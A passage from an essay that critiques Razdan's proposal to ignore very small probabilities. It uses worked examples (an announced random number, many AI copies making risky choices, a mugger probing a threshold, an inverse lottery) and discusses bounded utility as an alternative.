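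Razdan argues that no evidence can make a hypothesis below the threshold more credible than a failure of reasoning, because a failure would explain the same evidence. That is true only if a failure would make the evidence as likely as the hypothesis would. When someone announces a random number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, a failure would not make that particular announcement as likely. An agent that permanently sets such probabilities to zero could not learn the number from the announcement.

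The partition problem is also worse for AI systems than for people because AI systems can make far more choices. Suppose a million copies of an agent each make 1,000 choices a day, and each choice carries a 10⁻¹¹ chance of a disaster. Every copy ignores the risk, but together they cause a disaster about once every 100 days. Razdan expects most catastrophic risks to have probabilities far above the threshold, and would leave the exceptions to specialized safety analysis. That works only if someone adds up the risk across all the choices before it is divided among the agents.

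A fixed threshold is also less useful against an adversary who knows it. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁰, a mugger can make a less outlandish claim, or produce a little evidence, until the agent puts the chance at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If he then promises 10¹² days, the offer is worth 200 days in expectation. Razdan allows the threshold to vary with the situation, but an adversary could find the current value by offering tickets with known odds and enormous prizes. If it lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁵, four offers that each halve the range of exponents would locate it to within an order of magnitude.

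An adversary can also profit from the risks the agent ignores. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an inverse lottery with 10,000 tickets. Every ticket holder receives $1 except one, who has to pay $20,000. The organizer makes about $10,000 from people who treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero. If an agent ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, the organizer could pay it 1 cent each time it accepts a 5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of losing a billion dollars. The agent would see a free cent each time, but would lose 4 cents on average.

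Razdan also recommends bounded utility as an option. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units, an offer just above the threshold is worth at most about 10⁻⁴ units, so promising a larger reward no longer works. But an agent with only the bound would also have refused that offer. It would have refused the inverse lottery too, provided a billion-dollar loss was well within the bound, whereas an agent that applies the threshold first ignores the loss. The agent could apply the threshold only to gains, but without a bound on losses it would then give in to Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens deaths instead of promising rewards.
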